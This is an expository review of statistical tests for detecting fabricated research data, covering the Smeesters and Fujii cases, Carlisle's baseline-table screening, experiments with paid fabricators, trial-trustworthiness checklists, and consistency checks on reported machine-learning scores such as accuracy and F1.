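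Smeesters suggested that he might have miscoded two questions, and said that he had dropped participants who failed an attention check. Neither explains why the means are so similar. Miscoding adds noise, which would push the means apart. Dropping careless participants reduces the noise within each condition, so any differences between the means would be larger relative to that noise.

Simonsohn (2014), in *Fake Data*, compares this case with Gregor Mendel's pea experiments, whose close fit to his predictions was about as improbable (7 chances in 100,000). Mendel's theory predicted exact proportions, so discarding a few plants or repeating a disappointing experiment could have brought his results closer to them. Smeesters's theory required only that the high scores exceed the low ones, so he had nothing to gain from making the six low means match, and selective reporting would not have made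 them match. This is a good argument against selective reporting as an innocent explanation, but it depends on knowing what the researcher wanted to find.

The first committee at Erasmus University found the results of two papers statistically highly unlikely. A follow-up committee examined 22 more articles. Retraction Watch's *Final report in Smeesters case serves up seven retractions* (2014) reports that the university found misconduct in seven papers in all.

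In both cases the printed numbers raised suspicion, and the raw data ruled out reporting errors and unusual distributions. Simonsohn mentions a third case in which he was almost certain of fraud but could not get the data, so the suspicion was never resolved. He advises checkers to test several papers by the same author, compare them with similar work by others, and contact the author privately before telling anyone else.

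### Baseline tables in randomised trials

Medical trials are better suited to variance tests because their design determines how much the groups should differ. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients receive which treatment. The published report usually includes a baseline table, which compares the groups before treatment on measures such as age, weight and blood pressure. Any difference in that table is due to chance, so its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. About a tenth of the p-values should be above .9 and a tenth below .1. Too many near 1 means the groups are too similar, and too many near 0 means they differ too much.

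In *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, Barnett (2023) points out that fabricators create closely matched groups to get their papers through peer review, but that the excessive similarity later exposes the fabrication.

The British anaesthetist John Carlisle turned this idea into a test. The checker calculates a p-value for each baseline variable from the printed means, SDs and group sizes, using simulations and standard tests, and keeps whichever result is closest to .5. Stouffer's method then combines the p-values into one for the whole trial. It converts each p-value to a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, and calculates

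Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k) / √k

Suppose a table has ten variables, each with a p-value of .80. Each value is ordinary by itself (z = 0.84), but combining all ten gives Z = 2.66 and a p-value of .996, so chance would produce groups this well matched only about four times in 1,000.

Rounding causes a problem at the first step. Suppose two groups of 50 patients have ages with an SD of 10 years, and the mean ages are printed in whole years. The printed means will be identical in about one trial in five, and a t-test on identical means gives a p-value of exactly 1. With one decimal place, this happens in only about 2% of trials. In *Rounding, but not randomisation method, non-normality, or correlation, affected baseline p-value distributions*, Bolland, Gamble and colleagues (2019) rounded the results of 13 of their own trials and found too many p-values above .9. Their solution is to compare suspicious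 trials with rounded results from genuine ones. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* uses such a reference distribution instead of an even distribution.

Skewed data could also distort the p-values, since the t-test works best with bell-shaped data. Bolland and colleagues found that 212 of their 319 baseline variables were probably not bell-shaped, but the p-values for these variables were spread about as evenly as those for the rest. Very skewed variables, such as length of hospital stay, cause more trouble, but few real trials consist entirely of them.

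Some researchers deliberately balance their groups through stratified randomisation. For example, they may divide patients by age and randomise each age group separately, so a close match on age is not suspicious. Bolland and colleagues tried eight methods of randomisation, including stratification, and found only small effects on the p-values, but they had left out the three variables that the stratification balanced. Their result therefore supports using the test on the other variables, and a checker should leave out the balanced ones.

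Correlation matters most at the second step. Heavier patients tend to have higher blood pressure, so groups that happen to match on weight will probably match on blood pressure too. Stouffer's method treats the two matches as independent evidence and makes the combined p-value too extreme. Bolland and colleagues found little effect from correlation, but they pooled individual p-values from many trials, and those remain evenly spread even when the p-values within each trial rise and fall together.

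### Fujii and the surveys that followed

Carlisle first used the method in 2012, on trials by the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii. Carlisle's original formula was wrong. When he and his colleagues replaced it with simulations in 2015, the number of Fujii's trials with a probability below 1 in 100,000 fell from 24 to 12. Chance should have produced none among the 158 trials they analysed. They also found 102 trials with a probability below .05, compared with about eight expected by chance.

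The correction therefore made the anomaly smaller but did not change the conclusion. Fujii lost his job, and the Association of Anaesthetists' *Carlisle Method highlights new spate of data inaccuracies in medical trials* (2019) reports 183 retractions. Klang and Olsson's *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* (2026) gives a more recent count of 172.

Fujii's case involved many trials by one author, but Carlisle's *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017) applied the method separately to each of 5,087 trials from eight journals. By chance, 10% of combined p-values should fall within .05 of 0 or 1. The actual share was 15.2% for unretracted trials and 43% for the 72 retracted ones. A much stricter cutoff of 1 in 10,000 flagged only eight of the retracted trials, seven of them Fujii's, along with 82 unretracted ones.

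For 43 unretracted trials, the probability was below one in a quadrillion, so some of the printed numbers had to be wrong. A mislabelled standard error can easily produce such a result. Suppose two groups of 100 patients have mean ages of 60 and 61 and an SD of 10. The difference gives t = 0.71 and an unremarkable p-value of .48. The standard error of each mean is 10/√100 = 1. If a paper reports that 1 as the SD, the checker gets t = 7.1, and the groups seem impossibly different. The opposite mistake, labelling the SD of 10 as a standard error, makes the groups seem too similar, because the checker converts the 10 to an SD of 100 and gets a p-value of .94.

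Klang and Olsson repeated the survey with 568 trials added to the medical database PubMed in February 2022. Of these, 26.2% had extreme combined p-values, again compared with an expected 10%. Mislabelling could explain nine of the 45 trials whose groups were too similar and 23 of the 104 whose groups were too different. Trials with stratified randomisation were no more likely than the others to have groups that were too similar. Correlation made a bigger difference, as the table shows.

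| Assumed correlation between baseline variables | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with groups too similar (5% expected) | 7.9% | 6.0% | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Trials with groups too different (5% expected) | 18.3% | 16.9% | 13.7% | 10.4% | 8.1% |

Correlations of 0.8 throughout a table are unrealistic. In Bolland and colleagues' trials, 77% of the correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2. But even assuming a correlation of 0.2 leaves only about 34 trials with overly similar groups, compared with the 28 expected by chance, and an excess that small could be due to chance. Klang and Olsson conclude that their results indicate problems with randomisation. That may be true of the trials whose groups differ too much, but the survey is weak evidence that many trials have groups that are too alike.

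A normal baseline table does not prove that a trial is genuine. Researchers who found nothing unusual in trials of spine treatments concluded that readers could generally assume the trials were genuine. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* rejects that inference, because only an investigation can establish whether fraud took place.

In 2016, the journal *Anaesthesia* decided to use Carlisle's method to screen every randomised trial it received. Carlisle's *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* covers 526 submissions from 2017 to 2020. He judged the data false in 44% of the 153 trials for which he had individual patients' records, but in only 2% of the others. Some of this gap may reflect which trials came with records, but it suggests that much false data goes undetected when only summary statistics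 are available.

### Adding up p-values that are too high

The reversed Fisher test is another way to combine p-values. The statistician Ronald Fisher's original method adds up the logarithms of the p-values to detect too many small ones. Chris Hartgerink and his colleagues reversed it to detect too many large ones:

χ² = −2 Σ ln(1 − (p − t)/(1 − t))

The sum covers only p-values above a threshold t. For a baseline table, t can be zero, which makes each term −2 ln(1 − p). A p-value of .50 adds 1.4 to the total, while one of .99 adds 9.2. If the p-values are spread evenly, the total follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom per p-value, so each p-value adds 2 on average.

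Hartgerink (2020), in *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science*, gives an example with ten p-values, and therefore 20 degrees of freedom. The total is 18.4 for simulated genuine data, close to the expected 20, but 118.0 for data that are too similar. A total that high would occur by chance less than once in a quadrillion tries and requires p-values that are typically about .997.

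Setting t to .05 restricts the test to nonsignificant results, so it can also check experiments in which the researchers predicted no difference. A fabricator may know that the p-values should be above .05 but not that they should also be spread evenly between .05 and 1.

The test can flag honest data. High p-values are common in tests of how well a model fits the data, and in one-tailed tests when the difference goes against the prediction. Rounding is a worse problem because it can make two printed means identical. If the p-value is then exactly 1, the formula takes the logarithm of zero and the total becomes infinite, so a checker who ignored this would flag a trial because of one rounded row.

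### Newer tests for baseline tables

Barnett's method uses the t-statistics for the differences between groups in the table instead of their p-values. In a genuine trial, these should be centred on zero with an SD of about 1. They cluster too tightly around zero if the groups are too similar (under-dispersion) and spread too widely if the groups are too different (over-dispersion). The model gives each trial a 50% prior chance of having an abnormal spread, updates it using the table, and flags the trial if the updated chance exceeds 95%. The method can handle percentages as well as means.

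Barnett compared the model with a standard test of whether p-values are evenly spread, using 500 simulated trials of each kind.

| Simulated trials | Flagged by the p-value test | Flagged by Barnett's model |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, means with little rounding | 6.0% | 0% |
| Genuine, heavily rounded | 21.2% | 3.0% |
| Genuine, small groups with yes-or-no data | 31.6% | 1.6% |
| Genuine, skewed | 43.8% | 1.2% |
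| Genuine, strongly correlated | 6.4% | 11.0% |
| Half the numbers copied from one group to the other | 95.0% | 16.0% |

The first five rows give false positive rates. The model does much better than the p-value test on rounded and skewed data, though strong correlation still causes false positives. But it misses 84% of the tables with copied numbers. A difference between groups cannot be smaller than zero, so it takes many rows of small differences to show that a table is too uniform, while a single huge difference can show that the groups differ too much. Checkers can get more rows by combining several trials by the same author, as Carlisle did with Fujii.

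When Barnett ran the model on 2,245 published trials, it flagged 3.6% as too similar and 18.3% as too different. Many of the most extreme cases were mistakes. One supposed trial was a study that had matched its control group by age and gender, and another paper had labelled proportions as percentages, which made both groups seem to have many zeros. Other flags were harder to dismiss, such as a trial in which all 12 t-statistics lay between −0.7 and 0.5. That would happen about once in 15,000 trials if the rows were independent, but Barnett had searched more than 2,000 trials, so the result justifies only a question to the authors.

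Hujoel and Hujoel (2026), in *Unusual outcome variances as a method to identify potentially problematic clinical trials*, look for the opposite anomaly, a large difference in spread between the groups' results after treatment. Such a difference is suspicious because treatments usually change the spread of patients' results very little. Their measure divides each group's SD by its mean and compares the two ratios. Standard errors mislabelled as SDs barely affect it if both groups have the same mislabelling and similar sizes. It flagged 19 of 226 diabetes trials, and closer examination raised further concerns about 18 of the 19. In their simulations the test rarely flagged legitimate trials, but they caution that nobody can measure its sensitivity well without knowing how people manipulate trial data.

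### Test results that agree

The test of insufficient variance applies the same reasoning to the main results of several studies. The checker converts each result to a z-score. The z-scores should have a variance of about 1 if the studies all have the same chance of detecting an effect, and a larger variance if the studies differ in size or in the strength of the effect. A variance well below 1 is therefore suspicious.

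Suppose a paper reports four experiments with p-values of .045, .04, .03 and .02. The z-scores are 2.00, 2.05, 2.17 and 2.33, and their variance is only 0.02. Multiplying the variance by three, one less than the number of studies, gives a chi-square statistic of 0.06 with three degrees of freedom. Chance would produce a value this low about four times in 1,000.

Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, ran the test on 61 articles about cheating and lying that each reported more than one result. The test flagged 11 (18%), when no more than about 5% should have failed by chance. It is conservative because real differences between studies raise the variance and can hide a problem.

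A flag from this test is weak evidence of fabrication, because selective reporting also reduces the variance. If the average z-score is 2 and researchers publish only results above the significance threshold of 1.96, the variance falls to about 0.37. Bartoš found strong signs of such selection across the dishonesty studies as a whole, including a sharp peak of results just above the threshold. The 11 flagged articles may therefore have left out their failed experiments.

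## How well the tests separate fabricated from genuine human research

Many of these tests became known through cases such as Fujii's and Smeesters's, in which somebody was already suspicious. Those cases show that a test can catch a fabricator, but not how often it would miss one or flag an honest researcher. Measuring those error rates requires data known to be fabricated and genuine data of the same kind.

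### Psychologists paid to invent results

Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues (2019) collected fabricated data for *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* by emailing 1,000 psychologists and offering a $30 gift card for inventing the results of four anchoring experiments, plus $50 for the three people whose inventions were hardest to detect. Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Participants in such a study might estimate the height of Mount Everest after reading a figure that is much too high or much too low.

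Thirty-nine psychologists each made up 16 means and 16 SDs for men and women given high and low anchors. The numbers had to show an anchoring effect but no effect of sex, and a spreadsheet displayed a tick when they did. The genuine results came from 36 laboratories that had run the same experiments for Many Labs, a large replication project in which no single laboratory had much to gain from cheating.

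Hartgerink's dissertation measures each method by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen fabricated data set as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing would score .5 and a perfect method 1. The flags in the table use a significance level of .01.

| Method | AUROC | Fabricated sets flagged | Genuine sets flagged |
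|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed Fisher test on sex differences | .50 | 12 of 39 | 6 of 36 |
| Reversed Fisher test on interactions between sex and anchor | .52 | 11 of 39 | 8 of 36 |
| Variance test, all SDs treated as comparable | .54 | 39 of 39 | 36 of 36 |
| Variance test, SDs compared only within the same question and anchor | .83 | 9 of 39 | 0 of 36 |
| Best combination of the two kinds of test | .68 | 25 of 39 | 15 of 36 |
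| Size of the anchoring effect | .73 to .76 | No cutoff used | No cutoff used |

When the psychologists invented results that showed no effect, the p-values were spread much like those of genuine results. Hartgerink had expected them to cluster near 1, as in Fujii's trials.

The two variance tests in the table differ only in one assumption. The first assumes that estimates of Everest's height vary as much as estimates of the number of babies born in a day, which is unrealistic, and it flagged every data set. The second drops that assumption. It flagged none of the genuine sets, but it missed 30 of the 39 fabricated ones. Its true false positive rate could still be above zero, since a test with a rate of 8% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 36 genuine sets. Hartgerink also found this version after the planned one had failed, and it was the best of 28 variations, so it would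 probably do worse on new data.

### Perfect ranking, useless alarm

In a second experiment, 28 researchers at Dutch and Flemish universities invented raw data for the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word that may spell a different colour. They received €100 each and could take as long as they liked. They supplied the mean and SD of the response times in both conditions for each of 25 imaginary participants. The comparison data came from 21 genuine samples.

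| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First digits | .02 to .55 |
| Last digits | .38 to .51 |
| Correlations among the means and SDs | .55 to .84 |
| Last digits, variance and correlations combined | .96 |
| Size of the Stroop effect | .98 |
| Variance test | 1.00 |

An AUROC of .02 means the genuine data nearly always looked more suspicious than the fabricated data. The invented response times followed Benford's law more closely than the real ones, though neither followed it well. The last digits didn't distinguish fabricated from genuine data either, even when people had made up the numbers without a random-number generator.

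The variance test ranked every fabricated set as more suspicious than every genuine one. But all 49 sets, including the 21 genuine ones, had p-values of .006 or less, so a checker using the usual .05 threshold would have flagged them all. The test separated the two groups only because Hartgerink could compare the fabricated data with genuine data from the same task. A checker reading a paper about a new experiment has no such data for comparison.

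Hartgerink and his colleagues oppose running such tests automatically on large numbers of papers, mainly because a wrong assumption about the data can make a test flag everything or nothing, and an automated system would not detect the error. Fabrication is also rare, so even a good test may flag more genuine papers than fabricated ones.

They see a role for the better methods in peer review and formal investigations, alongside other evidence. If a test flags a paper, they want someone who doesn't know the result to do the follow-up, because a person who expects fraud will read ordinary oddities as confirmation. They also warn that passing a test doesn't prove innocence, since invented data can be realistic in one respect and absurd in another.

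Real fraudsters may have more time and practice than the experiments' paid volunteers, and may have a career at stake. The experiments also left out GRIM, GRIMMER and SPRITE, which did not suit this kind of data.

### Retracted papers and their neighbours

Crone (2025), in *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, tested 70 psychology articles retracted for fabricated or falsified data and compared them with 366 control articles. Where possible, the controls came from the same journal and year and used similar methods.

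| | Retracted | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Means that passed GRIM | 98.0% of 831 | 98.5% of 596 |
| Means and SDs that passed GRIMMER | 97.6% of 709 | 98.5% of 458 |
| Test results with an inconsistency that did not affect significance | 5.87% of 1,039 | 9.27% of 5,017 |
| Test results with a decision error | 0.87% of 1,039 | 1.77% of 5,017 |
| Median effect size (d) | 0.95 | 0.57 |

According to statcheck, the retracted papers were more accurate. Crone suggests that fraudsters may take extra care to avoid attention. Or many of them may have invented a data file and left the statistics to software. The difference could also be due to chance. Statcheck could read results in only 34 of the retracted articles, and 19 of those had at least one of the smaller inconsistencies, compared with 129 of 195 controls, which is not a statistically significant difference.

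Crone also suggests that an unusually clean paper might be a subtle hint of fabrication. His figures give little support for this, because about a third of the control articles had none of the smaller inconsistencies either. Treating accuracy as suspicious would mostly flag careful researchers.

The GRIM result has a more serious weakness. Papers seldom reported the size of each group, so Crone guessed it by dividing the total sample by the number of groups and rounding down. For 50 people in four groups, he would have used 12, although at least one group must have had more. If a group actually had 13 members whose ratings added up to 54, their mean would be 4.15, which is impossible for 12 people. Ten of the 13 decimal endings possible for a group of 13 would fail the test if the checker assumed 12.

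Wrong guesses about group sizes should therefore have produced many false failures, but about 98% of the means passed in both groups. Perhaps most guesses were right, or perhaps many of the means had little chance of failing, for example because they were printed to one decimal place. Brown and Heathers found impossible values in half of the articles they could test, while Crone found them in 11 of 103. Crone rightly acknowledges that the guesses may make his result inconclusive. The comparison does not support using GRIM to detect fraud, but it is not a fair test of GRIM with correct group sizes.

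Crone coded all the means and SDs himself, and nobody checked his coding. Retracted papers are also an unrepresentative sample, because they include only the fabrications that somebody caught. Many came from social psychology, where Stapel published, so the results may partly reflect his particular habits.

### Suspiciously large effects

Effect size was the only measure that separated fabricated from genuine research in both Hartgerink's and Crone's work. Crone used Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' means divided by their combined SD. In the sleep study, the means differed by 1.6 points and the combined SD was 1, so d was 1.6.

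Fabricators seem to overestimate how strong real effects are. In the anchoring experiments, the median invented effect was a correlation of .89, compared with .66 in the genuine data. Squaring these correlations shows that the anchor explained 79% of the variation in people's answers in the invented results and 44% in the real ones. More than half of the invented effects were larger than any the 36 laboratories had found. In the Stroop experiment, only three of the 28 invented effects fell within the range of the genuine ones.

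Some effects are too large to be credible on any topic. Questionnaires measure people imperfectly, which limits how well one questionnaire can predict another. Apart from sampling error, the proportion of variation two measures share should not exceed the product of their reliabilities, so the limit is 56% for reliabilities of .7 and .8. Hartgerink notes that investigators of the Stapel case found effects above this limit, including some that explained up to 95% of the variation. He suggests that a correlation above .95 could serve as a first screen.

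Less extreme effects are harder to interpret, because honest research can exaggerate effects too. With five people in each group, a difference reaches significance only if d is at least 1.46. If journals publish mainly significant results, published small studies will report large effects even when the researchers are honest. The sleep study's d of 1.6 is an example. Crone matched his controls by journal and year but not by sample size, so some of the difference he found may reflect smaller studies.

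He also compared the effects in each retracted paper with those in its own control papers. The retracted paper's effects were significantly larger in 19 of 36 cases, which implies a sensitivity of about 53%. He did not run the same comparison on the control papers, so the false positive rate is unknown. Data fabricated with random-number generators may also be harder to detect. In the anchoring experiments, effect size had an average AUROC of .80 for people who invented numbers unaided but only .60 for the 11 who said they had used a generator. The Stroop experiment showed no such difference, and both comparisons used small samples.

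### What patients' records reveal

Carlisle's *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* gives the best indication of how much fabrication cannot be seen in the printed numbers. For some of the trials he screened, he also had a spreadsheet of each patient's measurements. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data were bad enough that a journal would have retracted it.

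| | Trials | False data found | Zombies |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patients' records | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without patients' records | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| Submitted before the change of policy in March 2019 | 314 | 12 (4%) | 8 (3%) |
| Submitted afterwards | 212 | 61 (29%) | 35 (17%) |

The first two rows exaggerate the value of the records, because Carlisle did not choose the 153 trials at random. Until early 2019 he asked for records only when he was suspicious. After that, the journal routinely asked for them for trials from seven countries with many submissions, including China, Egypt and India.

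The last two rows are better evidence because they include every trial, whether or not he saw its records. The share whose records he saw rose from 5% to 65%, and the share in which he found false data rose from 4% to 29%. If false data were equally common in both periods, about 90 of the earlier trials contained some, but he found it in only 12.

Carlisle's test of baseline tables would have missed most of the 73 trials with false data, because 61 of them had a p-value above .01. It would have flagged about 16% of the trials with false data and 3% of the others. Both rates are rough because he never saw the records of most trials that passed.

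Summary statistics can hide copying that is visible in the full data. Suppose someone has ratings from five good sleepers but wants to report ten, so they copy the five ratings. The mean is still 4.4, and the SD falls only from 1.14 to 1.07. Both numbers pass GRIM and GRIMMER because a real set of whole numbers produced them. The full list, however, shows the same five ratings twice in the same order. Summaries also contain far fewer numbers to check. A typical trial report gives ten means and SDs for its baseline measurements, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells.

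Even in a spreadsheet, copying can be hard to see. In one case, Carlisle noticed repeated sequences of numbers only at the paper's fourth revision, and the authors said an uncredited medical student had made up the data. In another case, a trial the journal had already published, he saw the copied blocks only after sorting 536 patients by age, height and weight.

Summary statistics alone were occasionally enough to cast doubt on a trial. One trial reported 32 counts of patients, all of them even. If odd and even counts were equally likely and independent, that would happen about once in four billion trials. In another trial, 21 of the 23 reported p-values were wrong.

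These judgements were Carlisle's opinion alone, and his category of false data included impossible values and wrong calculations as well as copying. He was also quicker to distrust authors who had submitted false data before, and he asks whether he was biased against trials from China and Egypt. In *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, Ioannidis (2020) notes that nobody measured whether a second editor would have agreed. He adds that Carlisle caught the clumsy cases, and that more skilful manipulators may have produced spreadsheets that looked clean. Ioannidis's own estimate of the worldwide total is much less reliable, because it applies the journal's rates to whole countries. The rate for Egypt, for example, comes from seven trials.

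A later study supports the central finding. Bramley (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, found that identifying problematic trials often depended on patients' records. The problematic trials all came from single centres and tended to have fewer authors, but he could not otherwise reliably distinguish them from other trials.

### Why a real error may say nothing about fraud

A flag is evidence of fabrication only if it appears more often in fabricated papers than in genuine ones. In Crone's sample, 17.6% of the retracted articles that statcheck could read had a decision error, compared with 25.1% of the controls. If those rates held generally, finding a decision error would make fabrication slightly less likely, though the error would still need correcting.

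Crone's own thesis contains two inconsistencies. The only whole numbers that fit his GRIM results are passes for 814 of 831 means and 587 of 596, which add up to 1,401 of 1,427, or 98.2%. The thesis gives the overall pass rate as 98.1%. It also reports an estimate of 0.71 with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 0.48, which should contain the estimate. Both flags are correct, but neither is a reason to suspect him of inventing anything. He has put his data and code online, so anyone can look for the cause.

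Even an extremely small p-value may have an innocent cause. The *New England Journal of Medicine* decided to investigate trials whose baseline tables had a p-value below .01. One was PREDIMED, a famous diet trial with a p-value below 10⁻²¹, and the journal retracted the paper. Carlisle describes it as the only case of false data he had previously detected that did not involve deceit. The p-value correctly ruled out ordinary random allocation, but it could not show why the allocation had gone wrong.

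The checks can also produce false alarms. In *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks*, Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) had volunteers apply 72 checks to 95 trials from Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on medical treatments. About a fifth of the trials failed or possibly failed a check of whether their statistical results were correct, and 28% failed or possibly failed a comparison of the groups' baseline variances. Some of the problems with statistical results may only have reflected rounding, and the recommended method for comparing variances produces too many false alarms when data are skewed.

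The volunteers ended up with some concerns about 25% of the trials and serious concerns about 6%. Removing all these trials would have left 22% of the analyses with none, though more than half had contained only one to begin with. Wrongly flagging a trial can therefore deprive patients of useful evidence as well as damage a researcher's reputation.

### What reviewers and journals do with a flag

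Reviewers using INSPECT-SR, the checklist that grew out of that exercise, weigh the answers in each of four areas, record no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns for each, and give reasons. The overall verdict should normally be at least as severe as the worst of the four. There is no pass mark, and failing one check does not automatically discredit a trial.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that two people assess every eligible trial separately, agree on a verdict, and contact the trial's authors about anything unclear. Reviewers should leave out trials that raise serious concerns. If a trial raises only some concerns, they should run the analysis with and without it to see whether the answer changes. Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence* stresses that reviewers can do all this without proof of deliberate wrongdoing. That suits reviewers,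 who need to know whether to rely on a result and have no power to investigate its authors. Checking every trial is also fairer than checking only those from distrusted countries or teams. In user testing, the median assessment took 45 minutes.

Other reviewers use a fixed cutoff score. The meta-analysis *Oral misoprostol (PGE1) vs vaginal dinoprostone (PGE2) for labor induction* applied a checklist called TRACT to trials whose authors had not shared patients' records. Two people scored each trial and contacted its authors if necessary. Trials scoring 8 or less were considered trustworthy, a cutoff the meta-analysis calls arbitrary. A cutoff makes decisions more consistent, but a trial just above it may differ very little from one just below.

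Journals can demand more because authors want to publish in them. *Ask, and it shall be given you* reports that for nine months from June 2023, *Anaesthesia* asked for anonymised patient records and statistical code for every trial it sent to peer review. This avoids singling anyone out, but someone has to read the files. Carlisle told Ioannidis that he spent an average of three hours on each trial with a spreadsheet.

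When records look false, the journal first asks the authors for an explanation. *Anaesthesia* published two of the flagged trials after the authors corrected what Carlisle considered minor, unintentional errors. If the explanation is not credible, the journal can ask the authors' university or hospital to investigate, but Carlisle reports great difficulty getting institutions to do so. For the trial with 536 patients, the journal published a statement of concern and was still waiting for the institution's findings more than a year later.

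Journals usually reject a suspect unpublished paper, and its authors can then send it elsewhere. Confidentiality rules prevent editors from warning one another. Carlisle found that about a third of the trials with false data were later published, including 15 that he had classed as zombies.

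## Consistency checks for machine-learning results

Psychologists and medical editors developed most of these tests for studies of people. Papers written by AI agents have so far mostly reported computer experiments, with few t-tests, rating scales or baseline tables, so statcheck applies to few of their results. But their tables can still be checked for consistency, because many of the scores are fractions with a known denominator and others can be calculated from numbers in the same row.

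### Accuracy moves in steps

The GRIM test applies to accuracy, the share of test items that a model gets right, because accuracy is the mean of answers scored 1 or 0. On a test of 250 items, accuracy can only change in steps of 0.4 percentage points. A model with 218 right answers scores 87.2% and one with 219 scores 87.6%, so a reported accuracy of 87.3% is impossible.

For percentages with D decimals and a test of N items, GRIM's formula for the share of random values it rejects becomes:

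share rejected = 1 − N/10ᴰ⁺²

Researchers often run a model several times and report the average. Five runs on 250 items give 1,250 answers, which shrinks the steps between possible scores to 0.08 percentage points. Every value with one decimal is possible at that step size, so the check can't detect a false one. With two decimals, 87.36% is possible (1,092 of 1,250) but 87.35% is not, and the check would flag about seven in eight random values.

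| Test items | One run, one decimal | One run, two decimals | Five runs, one decimal | Five runs, two decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 50% | 95% |
| 250 | 75% | 97.5% | 0% | 87.5% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As with GRIM, the checker may have the wrong number of items. If the evaluation crashed on five of the 250 items and the researchers left them out, 214 right answers out of 245 would be 87.3%. The check also fails if the test gives partial credit, or if the paper averages the accuracy for each subject instead of pooling the questions.

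### F1, precision and recall

Suppose a program looks for tumours in scans. Precision (P) is the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the tumours that it finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

A paper that reports a precision of 98.7 and a recall of 98.4 could correctly print an F1 of either 98.5 or 98.6, because the precision and recall are themselves rounded. F1 rises with both, so the ends of their rounding intervals give its limits. The lowest values, 98.65 and 98.35, give 98.4998, and the highest, 98.75 and 98.45, give 98.5998. A naive check uses only the printed values, gets 98.5498, rounds it to 98.5, and wrongly rejects 98.6.

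These scores come from a small table in *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) that illustrates what invented results can look like. The table's other two rows also pass the check.

The check is most useful for rows in which precision and recall are far apart. F1 is lower than their plain average by (P − R)²/(2(P + R)), which is only 0.0002 points here, where the two are close, so someone who wrote down the average would pass. With a precision of 90 and a recall of 60, the F1 is 72 and the average is 75, so the same shortcut would fail.

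Recalculating F1 from precision and recall can also lead a checker to reject correct averages. *Testing the consistency of performance scores reported for binary classification problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2024) gives an example with five parts of a data set, where the average precision is 0.7606 and the average recall is 0.7391. The F1 calculated from these averages is 0.7497, but the average of the five F1 scores is 0.7443. A checker must know which of these two values the paper reports.

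### Averages, gains and spreads

Many tables end with an average across test sets. Suppose a model scores 71.2, 64.8, 80.5 and 56.0. The average of these is 68.125, but rounding could have shifted each score, and therefore the average, by up to 0.05. The reported average should then be either 68.1 or 68.2. This is a strong check because the margin stays at 0.05 however many test sets there are, but it assumes that larger test sets were not given more weight.

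A gain over a baseline has a wider rounding margin than a single score because both scores are rounded. If accuracy rises from 71.4% to 73.2%, the exact gain is between 1.7 and 1.9 percentage points, or between 2.4% and 2.7% of the baseline. A paper that reports this as "a 1.8% improvement" has probably confused percentage points with percent.

Huang and colleagues found that neighbouring numbers are more often linked by such differences and percentage changes in genuine tables than in invented ones. An invented table may therefore contain less arithmetic to check, but the absence of a link is not a contradiction.

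Standard deviations over a few runs can also take only certain values. Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of "87.2 ± 0.5" from three runs on 250 items. The three runs must total 654 correct answers, and the table shows the smallest spreads that this total allows.

| Right answers in the three runs | SD, dividing by 2 | SD, dividing by 3 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 218, 218, 218 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
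| 217, 218, 219 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 217, 217, 220 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 216, 218, 220 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Some software calculates the standard deviation by dividing by the number of runs instead of the number of runs minus one, but neither formula can give 0.5 here. A standard error can be 0.5, so the checker should find out what the "±" means before calling the number impossible.

A small spread is not suspicious in itself, because repeated runs normally use the same questions and a model tends to get the same ones right each time. If each run used 250 new questions, chance alone would give an SD of about 2.1 points. A variance test that applied this figure to runs on the same questions would flag many honestly reported results.

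### Searching for a possible set of counts

Fazekas and Kovács test all of a paper's scores together, whereas the checks above use one or two at a time. A classifier that sorts items into positives and negatives produces four counts, called a confusion matrix: true positives, false negatives, true negatives and false positives. If the paper gives the number of positives and negatives in the test set, only two of these counts are free to vary. The test searches for whole-number values of those two counts that would produce every printed score.

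*mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) describes a free Python package that runs these checks. In one example, the test set has 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, and the reported scores are an accuracy of 0.8464, a recall of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.4894. The recall means there are 81 true positives. The accuracy requires 931 right answers out of 1,100, so there must be 850 true negatives. That leaves 19 missed positives and 150 false alarms, which give an F1 of 162/331 = 0.4894, matching the reported value. An accuracy of 0.8474 would be impossible, because 932 right answers give 0.8473 and 933 give 0.8482.

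The program tries every possible number of true positives. For each one, it calculates which numbers of true negatives would fit each score and looks for a whole number that fits them all. It supports 20 scores and is fast enough for test sets with millions of items.

One worked example in the journal article fails the article's own test. It has 1,000 positives and 6,000 negatives, with an accuracy of 0.6801, an F1 of 0.4004 and a negative predictive value (the share of negative predictions that are correct) of 0.9401. The article's solutions are 743 true positives with 4,031 or 4,032 true negatives. Those counts give an accuracy of 0.6820 or 0.6821, not 0.6801, and no other counts fit all three printed scores. The printed 0.6801 is probably a typing error for 0.6821.

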